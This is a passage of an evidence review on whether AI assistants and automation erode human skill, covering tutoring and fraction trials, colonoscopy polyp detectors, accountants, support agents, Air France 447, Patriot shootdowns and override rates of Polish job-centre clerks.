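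The two assistants differed in accuracy as well as in how much they revealed, so comparing them can't establish that the hints alone prevented the harm. Both used GPT-4, which learned largely by predicting text that people had written, but only one measurably harmed learning. Since they shared a model, its training to imitate human writing can't explain the different results, though what each assistant did for the students could.

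Other evidence suggests that AI-written hints can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to practise mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. Its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints, so the study does not show that ChatGPT's hints were better.

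Without a comparison group, researchers can mistake the effect of an exam for an effect of AI. In a pilot analysis, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* compared students' scores on assignments where AI was available with their scores in supervised exams where it was not. The assignment scores were substantially higher, but assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes. Bastani's students all took the same exam under the same conditions, so such differences cannot explain the results.

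### Taking the assistant away after ten minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, 354 American adults recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while the group that never had AI solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. The researchers had given the assistant the correct answers, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

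The researchers' rule for excluding weak participants probably inflated this difference. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it, so more of the weakest people remained in the group with AI.

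In the second trial, Liu and colleagues corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before introducing the assistant. The group that had used AI solved 71 percent of the last three problems, against 77 percent for the other group, a smaller difference than in the first trial but still statistically significant. The AI group again skipped slightly more problems, but this time the difference could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them solve fewer problems.

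In the group with AI, the 61 percent who said afterwards that they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the comparison group. The 12 percent who said they had not used the assistant solved 89 percent.

This last figure shows why all such comparisons need caution. People who ignored the assistant did considerably better than people who never had one, although both groups worked without AI. The difference probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use available help, although the three easy problems at the start had not revealed it. A similar difference between people could explain much of the pattern among the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study.

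It is also more likely that the people with AI missed the practice that refreshed everyone else's memory, or were discouraged by suddenly losing the assistant, than that they forgot how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. Their pay did not depend on getting the answers right, so they had little reason to persist. An operator in an emergency would have far more reason. The effect may also wear off after a few more problems, but three final questions are too few to show this.

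### Lost skill and skill never acquired

The best evidence of lost skill comes from the pilots, and it is mostly indirect. The 747 pilots had once trained in navigating by radio beacons, but they no longer practised it and did it badly when tested. Nobody had recorded how well the same pilots navigated earlier, but it is unlikely that so many had always made such basic errors. The comparisons by recent practice and by fleet also suggest that hand-flying skill fades, since all those pilots had to learn it to get their licences, but these comparisons don't show whether any individual pilot got worse.

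Shen and Tamkin's trial is clear evidence of failure to acquire skill, because the engineers had no knowledge of Trio to lose and those with AI learned less of it. The Turkish trial mainly shows the same thing. However, its students had already met each topic in class, so the open assistant may also have kept some of them from consolidating what they had partly learned. Because both trials used random assignment, they support a firmer conclusion about cause than the pilot studies do, but the harm they found was mainly failure to learn rather than loss of existing skill.

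Macnamara and her colleagues hypothesise that AI assistants erode the judgement of people who are already experts, but neither kind of study tests this. A suitable trial would give an assistant to a random half of a group of experienced professionals, let them use it for months on work they had already mastered, and then take it away. Shen and Tamkin tested professionals, but on an unfamiliar tool and for about half an hour. Liu and her colleagues took AI away from people who already knew the task, but these were online participants doing school arithmetic. The closest evidence about experts at their own work comes from comparing doctors before and after they began using polyp detectors.

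## Before-and-after studies in clinics and offices

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and slowly withdraws it, looking for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so she removes them. Many clinics track each endoscopist's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

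These records are useful for studying the loss of skill. Polyp detectors mark suspicious spots on live colonoscopy video. If endoscopists come to depend on a detector, they should find fewer adenomas when they work without it. Three studies have looked for such a decline in doctors doing their ordinary work over several months or years. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported a decline in Poland. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found none in Japan, and neither did *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial.

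| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centres in Poland | One centre in Japan | Three clinics in Norway |
| When doctors worked without the detector | Three months before it arrived, and on some days in the three months after | Throughout three years, in half the rooms | Before using it, and after its removal |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all without the detector | 4,712, half of them with it | 5,013 across all phases |
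| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Change without the detector | From 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | No significant change |

### The fall in Poland

The 19 Polish endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Their centres installed detectors in late 2021 for a trial of bowel-cancer screening, in which the detector was on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues studied patients who had colonoscopies for reasons other than screening. Without a detector, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before the installation and in 145 of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

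The researchers also calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding an adenoma in the two periods. The odds were 226 to 569 (about 0.40) before and 145 to 503 (about 0.29) after, which gives a ratio of 0.73. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex and for differences between endoscopists lowered the ratio to 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

Choosing the days at random allows a fair comparison of days with and without the detector, but it does not make the earlier and later months comparable. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent. Across both periods, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. Age alone could explain the whole fall in the detection rate only if the share of older patients had dropped by about 29 percentage points. The median ages suggest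 a drop of 5 to 10 points, which would explain one or two points of the fall. The extra men should have raised the rate by about half a point, because men have more adenomas.

Age and sex therefore explain little of the fall, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of these colonoscopies in the three months after the installation, up from 795 in the three months before. Patients from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients had been referred. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers such differences a major concern. She also notes that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera. If they hurried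 to get through the waiting list, they could have missed more adenomas for reasons unrelated to the detector.

The results from days with the detector are also puzzling. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, a smaller share than they had found without any help before the installation. In an earlier randomised trial, the same detector raised the detection rate by about a fifth. If it had worked as well here, and the patients and endoscopists had stayed the same, the rate would have been about 34 percent. Something may have lowered the rate whether or not the detector was on. The patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have searched less carefully.

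Budzyń and his colleagues favour an explanation based on the endoscopists' behaviour. They suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of detectors because using AI had made endoscopists worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists who worked unaided in each trial had been using AI.

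The decline was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If everyone had kept their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients after the installation, and the five women accounted for about two thirds of this shortfall. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest declines. Budzyń and his colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has an unusually good three months by chance will probably do worse in the next three. Regression to the mean could explain why some centres declined more than others, but it explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers did not select the centres for their good results.

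### Lost skill or less careful searching

The researchers counted an average of only about 39 examinations with the detector per Polish endoscopist, although the doctors may have done others that were excluded. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience forgot what an adenoma looks like after so little time with the detector. Budzyń and his colleagues instead suggest that people who rely on such systems become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without them. Their study measured unaided performance, which can fall because a doctor has lost skill or because she is searching less carefully. A doctor who has become careless might improve as soon as she saw her own results, whereas one who has lost skill would need practice.

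They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy video when a detector was running, and another in which readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer. Both results fit with less careful searching. However, the people in these experiments had the aid or expected to have it, whereas the Polish endoscopists had to work without it.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, propose a more favourable explanation. An endoscopist who can rely on a detector might spend less effort checking every frame of the video and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need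 when the detector is absent or wrong.

The Polish figures for advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, give this explanation some support. Endoscopists found an average of 0.062 per colonoscopy before the installation and 0.063 after it, so they may have missed mainly less important growths. But the confidence interval for the difference extends to 0.03 in either direction, so the data would also fit a fall of nearly half. The researchers did not count sessile serrated lesions, flat polyps that can also turn into cancer. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori accept that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions because they are harder to spot.

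The reply describes the study as hypothesis-generating, not conclusive. It also says that performance fell once AI was withdrawn, which is misleading because the endoscopists were still using the detector on other days. A habit of relying on the detector might affect the next day's work but fade within weeks of its removal.

### After the detector is gone

The Norwegian trial did remove the detector. Thirteen endoscopists each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using it, 100 with it and 100 after its removal. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found a polyp of 5 mm or more.

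| Endoscopists | Before | With the detector | After its removal | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The small drop among the experienced endoscopists may reflect a change in their patients rather than in their skill. The odds ratio of 0.93 adjusts for differences between endoscopists but not between patients. The share of their patients under surveillance because of earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4 percent before the detector arrived to 8.0 percent after it was removed. Such patients are much more likely to have polyps, so this change alone would lower the detection rate by about 0.8 percentage points, most of the 1.1-point drop.

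The inexperienced endoscopists did better with the detector, but there is little sign that they learned from it. Their group average kept more than half of its improvement in the last phase, mainly because the most successful members did more of the work. Three of the seven had found polyps in more than a third of their patients even at the start, and their share of the group's colonoscopies rose from 41 percent in the first phase to 71 percent in the last, when three others did few. Once the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio was close to 1.

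The experienced endoscopists did no better with the detector than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been less enthusiastic about it, and some endoscopists found its sound disturbing. If they paid it little attention, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The trial is therefore a weak test of what happens to experts who do rely on a detector.

The study could also have missed a brief decline. The experienced endoscopists performed their last-phase colonoscopies, on average, about four months after those with the detector. If they had searched carelessly for the first two weeks and then recovered, the average for the whole phase would barely change. Comparing the first 20 colonoscopies after the detector was removed with later ones would test this better but would require many more endoscopists.

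Pedersen and colleagues also measured a different outcome from the Polish team. Missing a 3 mm adenoma could lower a Polish endoscopist's detection rate, but the Norwegian measure excluded polyps that small. If reliance on a detector mainly makes doctors overlook tiny adenomas, both results could be correct.

### Three years in Japan

In Okumura's study, half of the examination rooms had a detector, and endoscopists worked both with and without it from 2021 to 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the detector to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They also divided the endoscopists into a high-detection group, who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the detector was introduced, and a low-detection group, who had not.

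They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total updated after every examination. In a simple version with a target of 25 percent, an endoscopist gains 0.75 points when she finds an adenoma and loses 0.25 when she does not. Her total stays level over time if she finds adenomas in exactly 25 percent of patients, and rises by 5 points per 100 patients if she finds them in 30 percent. On a graph of the total, a constant upward slope means that her detection rate is steady and above the target. The slope gets steeper only if her rate is rising.

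In examinations without the detector, the high detectors' lines became steeper, while the low detectors' lines did not change significantly. Okumura and colleagues concluded that unaided performance did not decline. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the high detectors' improvement, because it would tend to lower the rates of people selected for good results. But endoscopists can improve over three years for many reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and the study had no group that never used a detector.

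*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. The editorial acknowledges that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the detector. In its comparison with Poland, it wrongly says that detection there fell especially among less experienced doctors, although all the doctors in that study were experienced.

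Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. The group examined without the detector had more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, and higher rates of larger and more abnormal adenomas. Henry and East suggest the detector may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

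In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura reports that endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without the detector and 16 with it, and 79 highly abnormal adenomas without it and 72 with it. The reply also gives percentages, which are 1.8% without the detector and 0.7% with it for cancers, and 4.6% and 3.0% for the adenomas. These fit the counts only if they are shares of all the growths found, about 1,700 without the detector and 2,400 with it. Finding more harmless polyps would lower such percentages even if endoscopists missed nothing serious. Per patient, these adenomas were almost equally common in the two groups.

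The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss as chance, since by a rough calculation it would arise that way about three times in 100. But the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and Okumura argues that finding growths this large is unlikely to depend on a detector's help. He thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching did not capture. If so, the matching may have missed other differences too, which would also weaken his evidence that unaided performance did not decline.

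### What the three studies allow

The Polish and Norwegian results overlap, although some review articles treat them as contradictory. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, for example, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The Polish data fit odds ratios from 0.53 to 0.89, and the data for experienced Norwegian endoscopists fit ratios from 0.76 to 1.12. A ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would be compatible with both, and would mean that an endoscopist who used to find adenomas in 28 percent of patients now finds them in 23 to 26 percent. A rough test of the difference between the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance alone could explain it, and the studies also measured different things.

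Together, the studies make a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely among experienced endoscopists, at least after as much use of the detector as those in the studies had. They don't rule out a smaller loss, or a larger one that occurs only while the detector is still in regular use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", its term for a finding from a single study or from designs open to confounding. This seems right, since the fall was large but the clinics also went through large changes that could have contributed to it.

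None of the three teams compared endoscopists who used a detector with similar colleagues who never had one over the same months. Researchers could separate the effect of the detector from changes in patients, workload and general experience by installing detectors at a random half of a large group of clinics and comparing unaided examinations between the two halves.

### Endoscopists who train with a detector

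A beginner who trains with a detector might never learn to find polyps without one. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked for this failure to learn among six new endoscopists in Poland, three trained with a detector and three without. They examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did unaided after training.

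The endoscopists who had trained with the detector found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. The detector-trained group also found serrated lesions more often, in 12.5 percent of patients compared with 7.1 percent. Where times were recorded, they spent about nine minutes withdrawing the camera, compared with eight for the others. The researchers think frequent alerts during training had taught them to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

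This is the opposite of what happened to the programmers who learned less with an AI assistant. One possible reason is that the trainees still had to steer the camera and look at the bowel themselves, while the programmers' assistant could write a whole program. But there were only three endoscopists in each group, and the researchers did not assign them to training at random. One or two unusually careful people could have produced much of the difference. The reported interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, does not account for this because it treats the 6,000 patients as independent.

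### Accountants without their software

The endoscopists had used their detectors for at most a few years, and the detectors took over only part of the work. Automation lasted longer and took over more of the work at an accounting firm. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study, published in 2018 by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was no longer available, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

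Rinta-Kahila and colleagues analysed the case further in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The software handled fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over several years. If a company buys a machine for €12,000 and expects it to last six years, the software might record a cost of about €167 each month. If the company sells the machine after 30 months, its remaining value in the accounts is €7,000, and someone has to remove the machine from the accounts and record any profit or loss on the sale. An accountant who now only approves the software's entries may not remember how to do this, even if she once did it every week.

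Their explanation is that relying on the software makes both workers and managers complacent. Workers pay less attention to what the software is doing, check its results less carefully and do less to maintain their own knowledge. As their skills fade, they depend on the software even more. Nobody notices the decline because the accounts still come out right. The firm learned what its accountants could no longer do only because it lost the software.

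The researchers relied on interviews at a single firm and had no test of the accountants' skills from before the software arrived. Some of the difficulty may have come from unfamiliar replacement procedures, and any accountants hired after the automation may never have learned the old ones. Still, trouble with routine tasks that people used to do is more direct evidence of forgetting than a detection rate that fell within three months. It also resembles what happened to the 747 pilots who had stopped practising navigation by radio beacons.

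The accounting software was not an AI system trained on human decisions, so the case suggests that automation can erode skill even when the system has not learned from such decisions. It does not show whether a system trained that way would have made the loss worse.

### Support agents during outages

Customer-support agents at a large software company had the opposite experience. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents as the company gradually introduced an AI assistant. During text chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly.

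Software outages sometimes disabled the assistant, which let the researchers see how agents managed without it. Agents who had been using it still handled chats faster during outages than they had before it was introduced. The improvement was greater among those who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely. This suggests that the agents had learned from the assistant, because their advantage should otherwise have disappeared when the suggestions stopped.

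The researchers concluded that agents had learned from the assistant. Its developers had trained it on past conversations and given extra weight to the replies of the company's best agents, so it could show a beginner how a skilled colleague would answer. Imitating the best agents may have made the assistant more helpful, although agents might have learned just as much from equally good replies from another source. The agents also kept practising, because they had to read each customer's message and decide what to send.

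Outages are short, however, and an agent may remember useful phrases for an afternoon but forget them after several months without help. The comparison was also of chat length, and a faster chat does not necessarily solve the customer's problem. Most importantly, the agents who gained most still had much to learn. The results do not show whether the best agents kept all their earlier skill, which is the main concern for experienced endoscopists and accountants.

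### Worry about losing skill

Surveys show that many people expect AI to weaken their skills, but they do not measure whether it has. In a survey of American clinicians by the health publisher Wolters Kluwer (2026), 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were concerned about deskilling. It covered 203 physicians and 152 nurses over four days in March 2026, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 68 percent of patients were concerned too, although patients have little way of knowing what their doctors can do unaided. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88 percent of physicians were concerned about skill loss, including those who were only mildly concerned. People Matters reports that 60 percent of the 8,800 employees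 IBM surveyed in various countries worried about AI eroding their skills. Three quarters of those who worried, or about 45 percent of all the employees, said that it had already happened to them. They may be right, but people often judge changes in their own skills badly, as the Turkish students with the open AI assistant did.

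## Accident investigations and records of overruled decisions

Accident investigators study fatal cases in which operators took over from automated systems, whereas participants in experiments with simulated failures know that nobody will die. Flight recorders sometimes let investigators follow the operators' actions second by second. Employers and software companies also record how often people overrule a machine during ordinary work. All these records describe operators doing their own jobs, but nobody collected them to find out whether automation weakens skill or control.

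### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), reconstructs the flight from its recorders, which were recovered after 23 months on the Atlantic seabed. About three and a half hours after take-off, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. The less experienced co-pilot was the pilot flying, which in cruise meant supervising the autopilot, while the other monitored.

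About eight minutes later, the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers had rejected the conflicting readings. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual automatic stall protection. In a stall, the angle at which the wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and the wings lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

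| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft rolls to the right. The pilot flying takes the controls, corrects the roll and pulls the nose up. |
| 11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds". The aircraft is climbing fast. |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again and shows that the aircraft has slowed by about 50 knots. |
| 46 | After two brief stall warnings earlier, the warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
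| 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft has stalled and is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

The pilots did not need to do anything difficult at first. When the BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without the pilot's stick inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled left but stayed at nearly the same height. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots set a known nose angle and thrust, which keep the aircraft at a safe speed even if no instrument can display it. Neither co-pilot called for this procedure.

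The investigators thought surprise could explain why the pilot flying first pulled up so sharply. They were less sure why he kept pulling up. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or trying to climb out of the cloud as he had wanted to do before the autopilot disconnected. He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast, since he later said so and tried to extend the speed brakes.

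### Training, displays and deskilling

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but they knew the scenario in advance, and it lacked the burst of error messages that appeared on the real flight. The co-pilots had practised responding to a stall warning only at low altitude, where an aircraft can raise its nose much further before it stalls. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The BEA called the pilot's stick movements abrupt and excessive for that altitude, and recommended regular practice in handling an approaching stall at high altitude.

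The displays made the problem hard to identify. The flight computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the pilots' screens listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, without showing this cause. The flight director also disappeared and reappeared several times. Shortly before the continuous stall warning began, it reappeared in a mode that indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and the pilot flying may have followed it.

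The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft had stalled. The computers were designed to disregard the angle of attack whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which stopped the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. The intermittent warning also made it harder for the captain to work out what was wrong, although the aircraft was probably beyond recovery by then.

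Later writers used the accident as an example of deskilling. In *The Human Factor* (2014), an article about the flight, the journalist and pilot William Langewiesche argued that automation makes emergencies rarer but leaves ordinary airline pilots less able to handle them. He may be right, but the BEA did not establish that these pilots had lost any skill. The pilot flying had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. The report does not give the share of those hours he flew by hand, and no earlier test recorded how well he could fly at high altitude.

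Two passages in the report come close to describing lost skill. One criticises training that limits pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills", which covers both failing to learn and forgetting. The other summarises an internal Air France review of earlier events, which found that long-haul and newly trained pilots sometimes flew poorly and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined. The review suggests that the airline's pilots had lost some skill, but the summary includes no measurements and is not about this crew in particular.

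The findings about this crew fit a failure to learn a skill better than the loss of one, because apparently nobody had taught the co-pilots to hand-fly at 35,000 feet. Automation may still have contributed, since an airline is unlikely to use simulator time on something the autopilot nearly always does. More hand-flying near airports, the kind of practice that simulator tests of pilots have mostly examined, might not have helped much, because an aircraft responds differently in thin air.

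The accident also matches Bainbridge's description of a sudden takeover. The pilots had been watching a calm flight, and within a few seconds they had to fly the aircraft and diagnose the problem with some information missing. Even a pilot with excellent hand-flying skill could have had trouble with the diagnosis.

### Thirteen crews who kept control

The investigators studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded on nine flights. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Some crews flew without a valid speed reading for much longer than the Air France pilots, in one case for three minutes and 20 seconds.

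The BEA found no sign that any of these crews applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable. They mostly held the aircraft's normal attitude or descended a little until the readings came back. Had one of the flights crashed, its accident report would probably have listed the failure to apply the procedure among the causes.

A fourteenth case was closer to Air France 447. When a Brazilian A330 operated by TAM lost its airspeed in 2003, both pilots pulled up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. They then pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The Air France pilot's first reaction was therefore not unique, but he failed to reverse it, and the consequences were much worse.

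These 13 flights don't show that crews almost always cope. The investigators could study only flights for which they had both recordings and crew reports, and they left out several others for lack of information. Even in a random sample, 13 successes out of 13 would be compatible with crews losing control in as many as a fifth of such events.

### Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the computer makes that decision while the operator monitors it. This mode suits attacks by ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to assess. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing its two crew, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April,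 killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew received no reply when they queried its electronic identification. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The battery was also waiting for communications equipment that would have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace.

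The crew had formal authority, since nothing happened until they fired. Their effective control was much weaker, because they had one minute to decide and little information besides the computer's classification. If they had no evidence that the classification was wrong, following it was a mistake but not automation bias.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes how automation changed the work of gun crews. In earlier decades, crews found targets by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them. As computers took over tracking and parts of the decision to fire, the job became supervisory control. The report groups the problems of supervisory control under loss of situation awareness and decay of skill.

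The report's evidence for both problems comes mostly from research on aviation, factories and other process control. The report is a primer for commanders and designers, and it mentions the shootdowns only briefly, attributing them to the misclassification of radar tracks. It includes no tests of Patriot operators with the automation off and no comparison of crews who had spent different amounts of time monitoring. It therefore gives good reasons to expect crews to lose skill but does not show that the crews of 2003 had lost any.

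Its evidence about training is more direct. US military boards of inquiry concluded that training had contributed to the shootdowns, and criticised air defence units for practices that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues similarly observed that trainees learned facts about air defence in a classroom and then learned in a simulator which buttons to press. They got little practice at the step in between, working out what to do in the current situation. A crew trained this way knows how to fire at a track labelled as a missile but has rarely had to judge whether the label is wrong.

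As with the Air France co-pilots, the problem was mainly that the Patriot crew hadn't acquired the skill. Lack of time may have mattered as much, since even a crew with excellent judgement can't check much in a minute. Neither accident is evidence about imitation, because nothing in the reports suggests that the autopilot or the Patriot's classification software was built by copying the decisions of skilled operators.

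### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that when a highly automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples was Air France 447.

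The idea fits only if the pilots had little effective control and received more than their share of the blame. Their control changed during the flight. In the first 46 seconds the aircraft responded normally to the stick, and the 13 other flights suggest that a crew that held it roughly level would have been safe. The pilots could change the outcome and had noticed that something was wrong, but the displays made it hard to understand what. The investigators thought that once the stall had developed, only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The captain, who came back after the stall developed, had the most formal authority but almost no effective control.

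The evidence on blame is mixed as well. The BEA does not assign blame, and its 41 recommendations went to aviation authorities and international bodies. Yet the summary near the front of its report lists six events that led to the accident, and five of them are things the crew did wrong or failed to do. The explanations involving training, displays and misleading warnings come about 180 pages later. A journalist who read only the summary could easily have written a story about incompetent pilots. But the pilots did not take all of the blame, since Airbus and Air France later stood trial for manslaughter.

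Elish's idea best fits what happened before the flight. Airlines, Airbus and the authorities knew that ice could block the probes. They accepted the risk partly because crews had a procedure to follow, but crews who lost their airspeed readings were not following it. Nobody noticed this pattern because none of the earlier flights had strayed far off course. Because the safety case depended on pilots following the procedure, the failure was bound to look like theirs when the probes froze again. Air France had begun fitting improved probes to its aircraft only two days before the accident.

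The moral crumple zone therefore explains part of this case. The pilot flying had some real control, because his movements of the stick put a flyable aircraft into a stall. But if the inquiry had examined only his actions, the next crew would have had the same displays and training.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write long reports about crashes, but rarely about flights on which an autopilot prevented an accident or a pilot noticed a fault and dealt with it in ten seconds. Accident reports can therefore show how a takeover went wrong, but not how often takeovers go wrong or whether automation makes flying safer overall. The study of 13 similar flights, which changes how we interpret the accident, was an unusual attempt to fill part of this gap.

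The Patriot shootdowns should also be compared with the number of opportunities for error. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in an area with 60 Patriot units. This created millions of opportunities for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be expected to kill somebody. Hawley and colleagues add that Patriots running automatically shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war. Nobody knows how often an operator saw a wrong classification and decided not to fire, because such a decision causes no accident to investigate.

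Investigators also know the outcome when they search the recordings for departures from good practice. They usually find some, because crews depart from procedures on uneventful flights too. To learn whether a particular departure makes accidents more likely, they would have to count how often it happens on ordinary flights as well.

### Polish employment clerks

Records of routine decisions avoid some of these problems because they include cases where nothing went wrong. From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, a computer calculated the profile, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases.

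Critics of automated decisions often cite this figure as evidence that human oversight is a formality. It may have been one in Poland, but the figure alone doesn't prove it. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The clerk changes a share *d* of the wrong profiles, and also changes a share *f* of the correct ones by mistake. Then

override rate = e · d + (1 − e) · f

Very different combinations give the same result. The table shows two invented offices that each handle 10,000 profiles.

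| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong profiles from the computer | 60 | 1,000 |
| Wrong profiles the clerks correct | 55 | 55 |
| Correct profiles the clerks change by mistake | 3 | 3 |
| Override rate | 0.58% | 0.58% |
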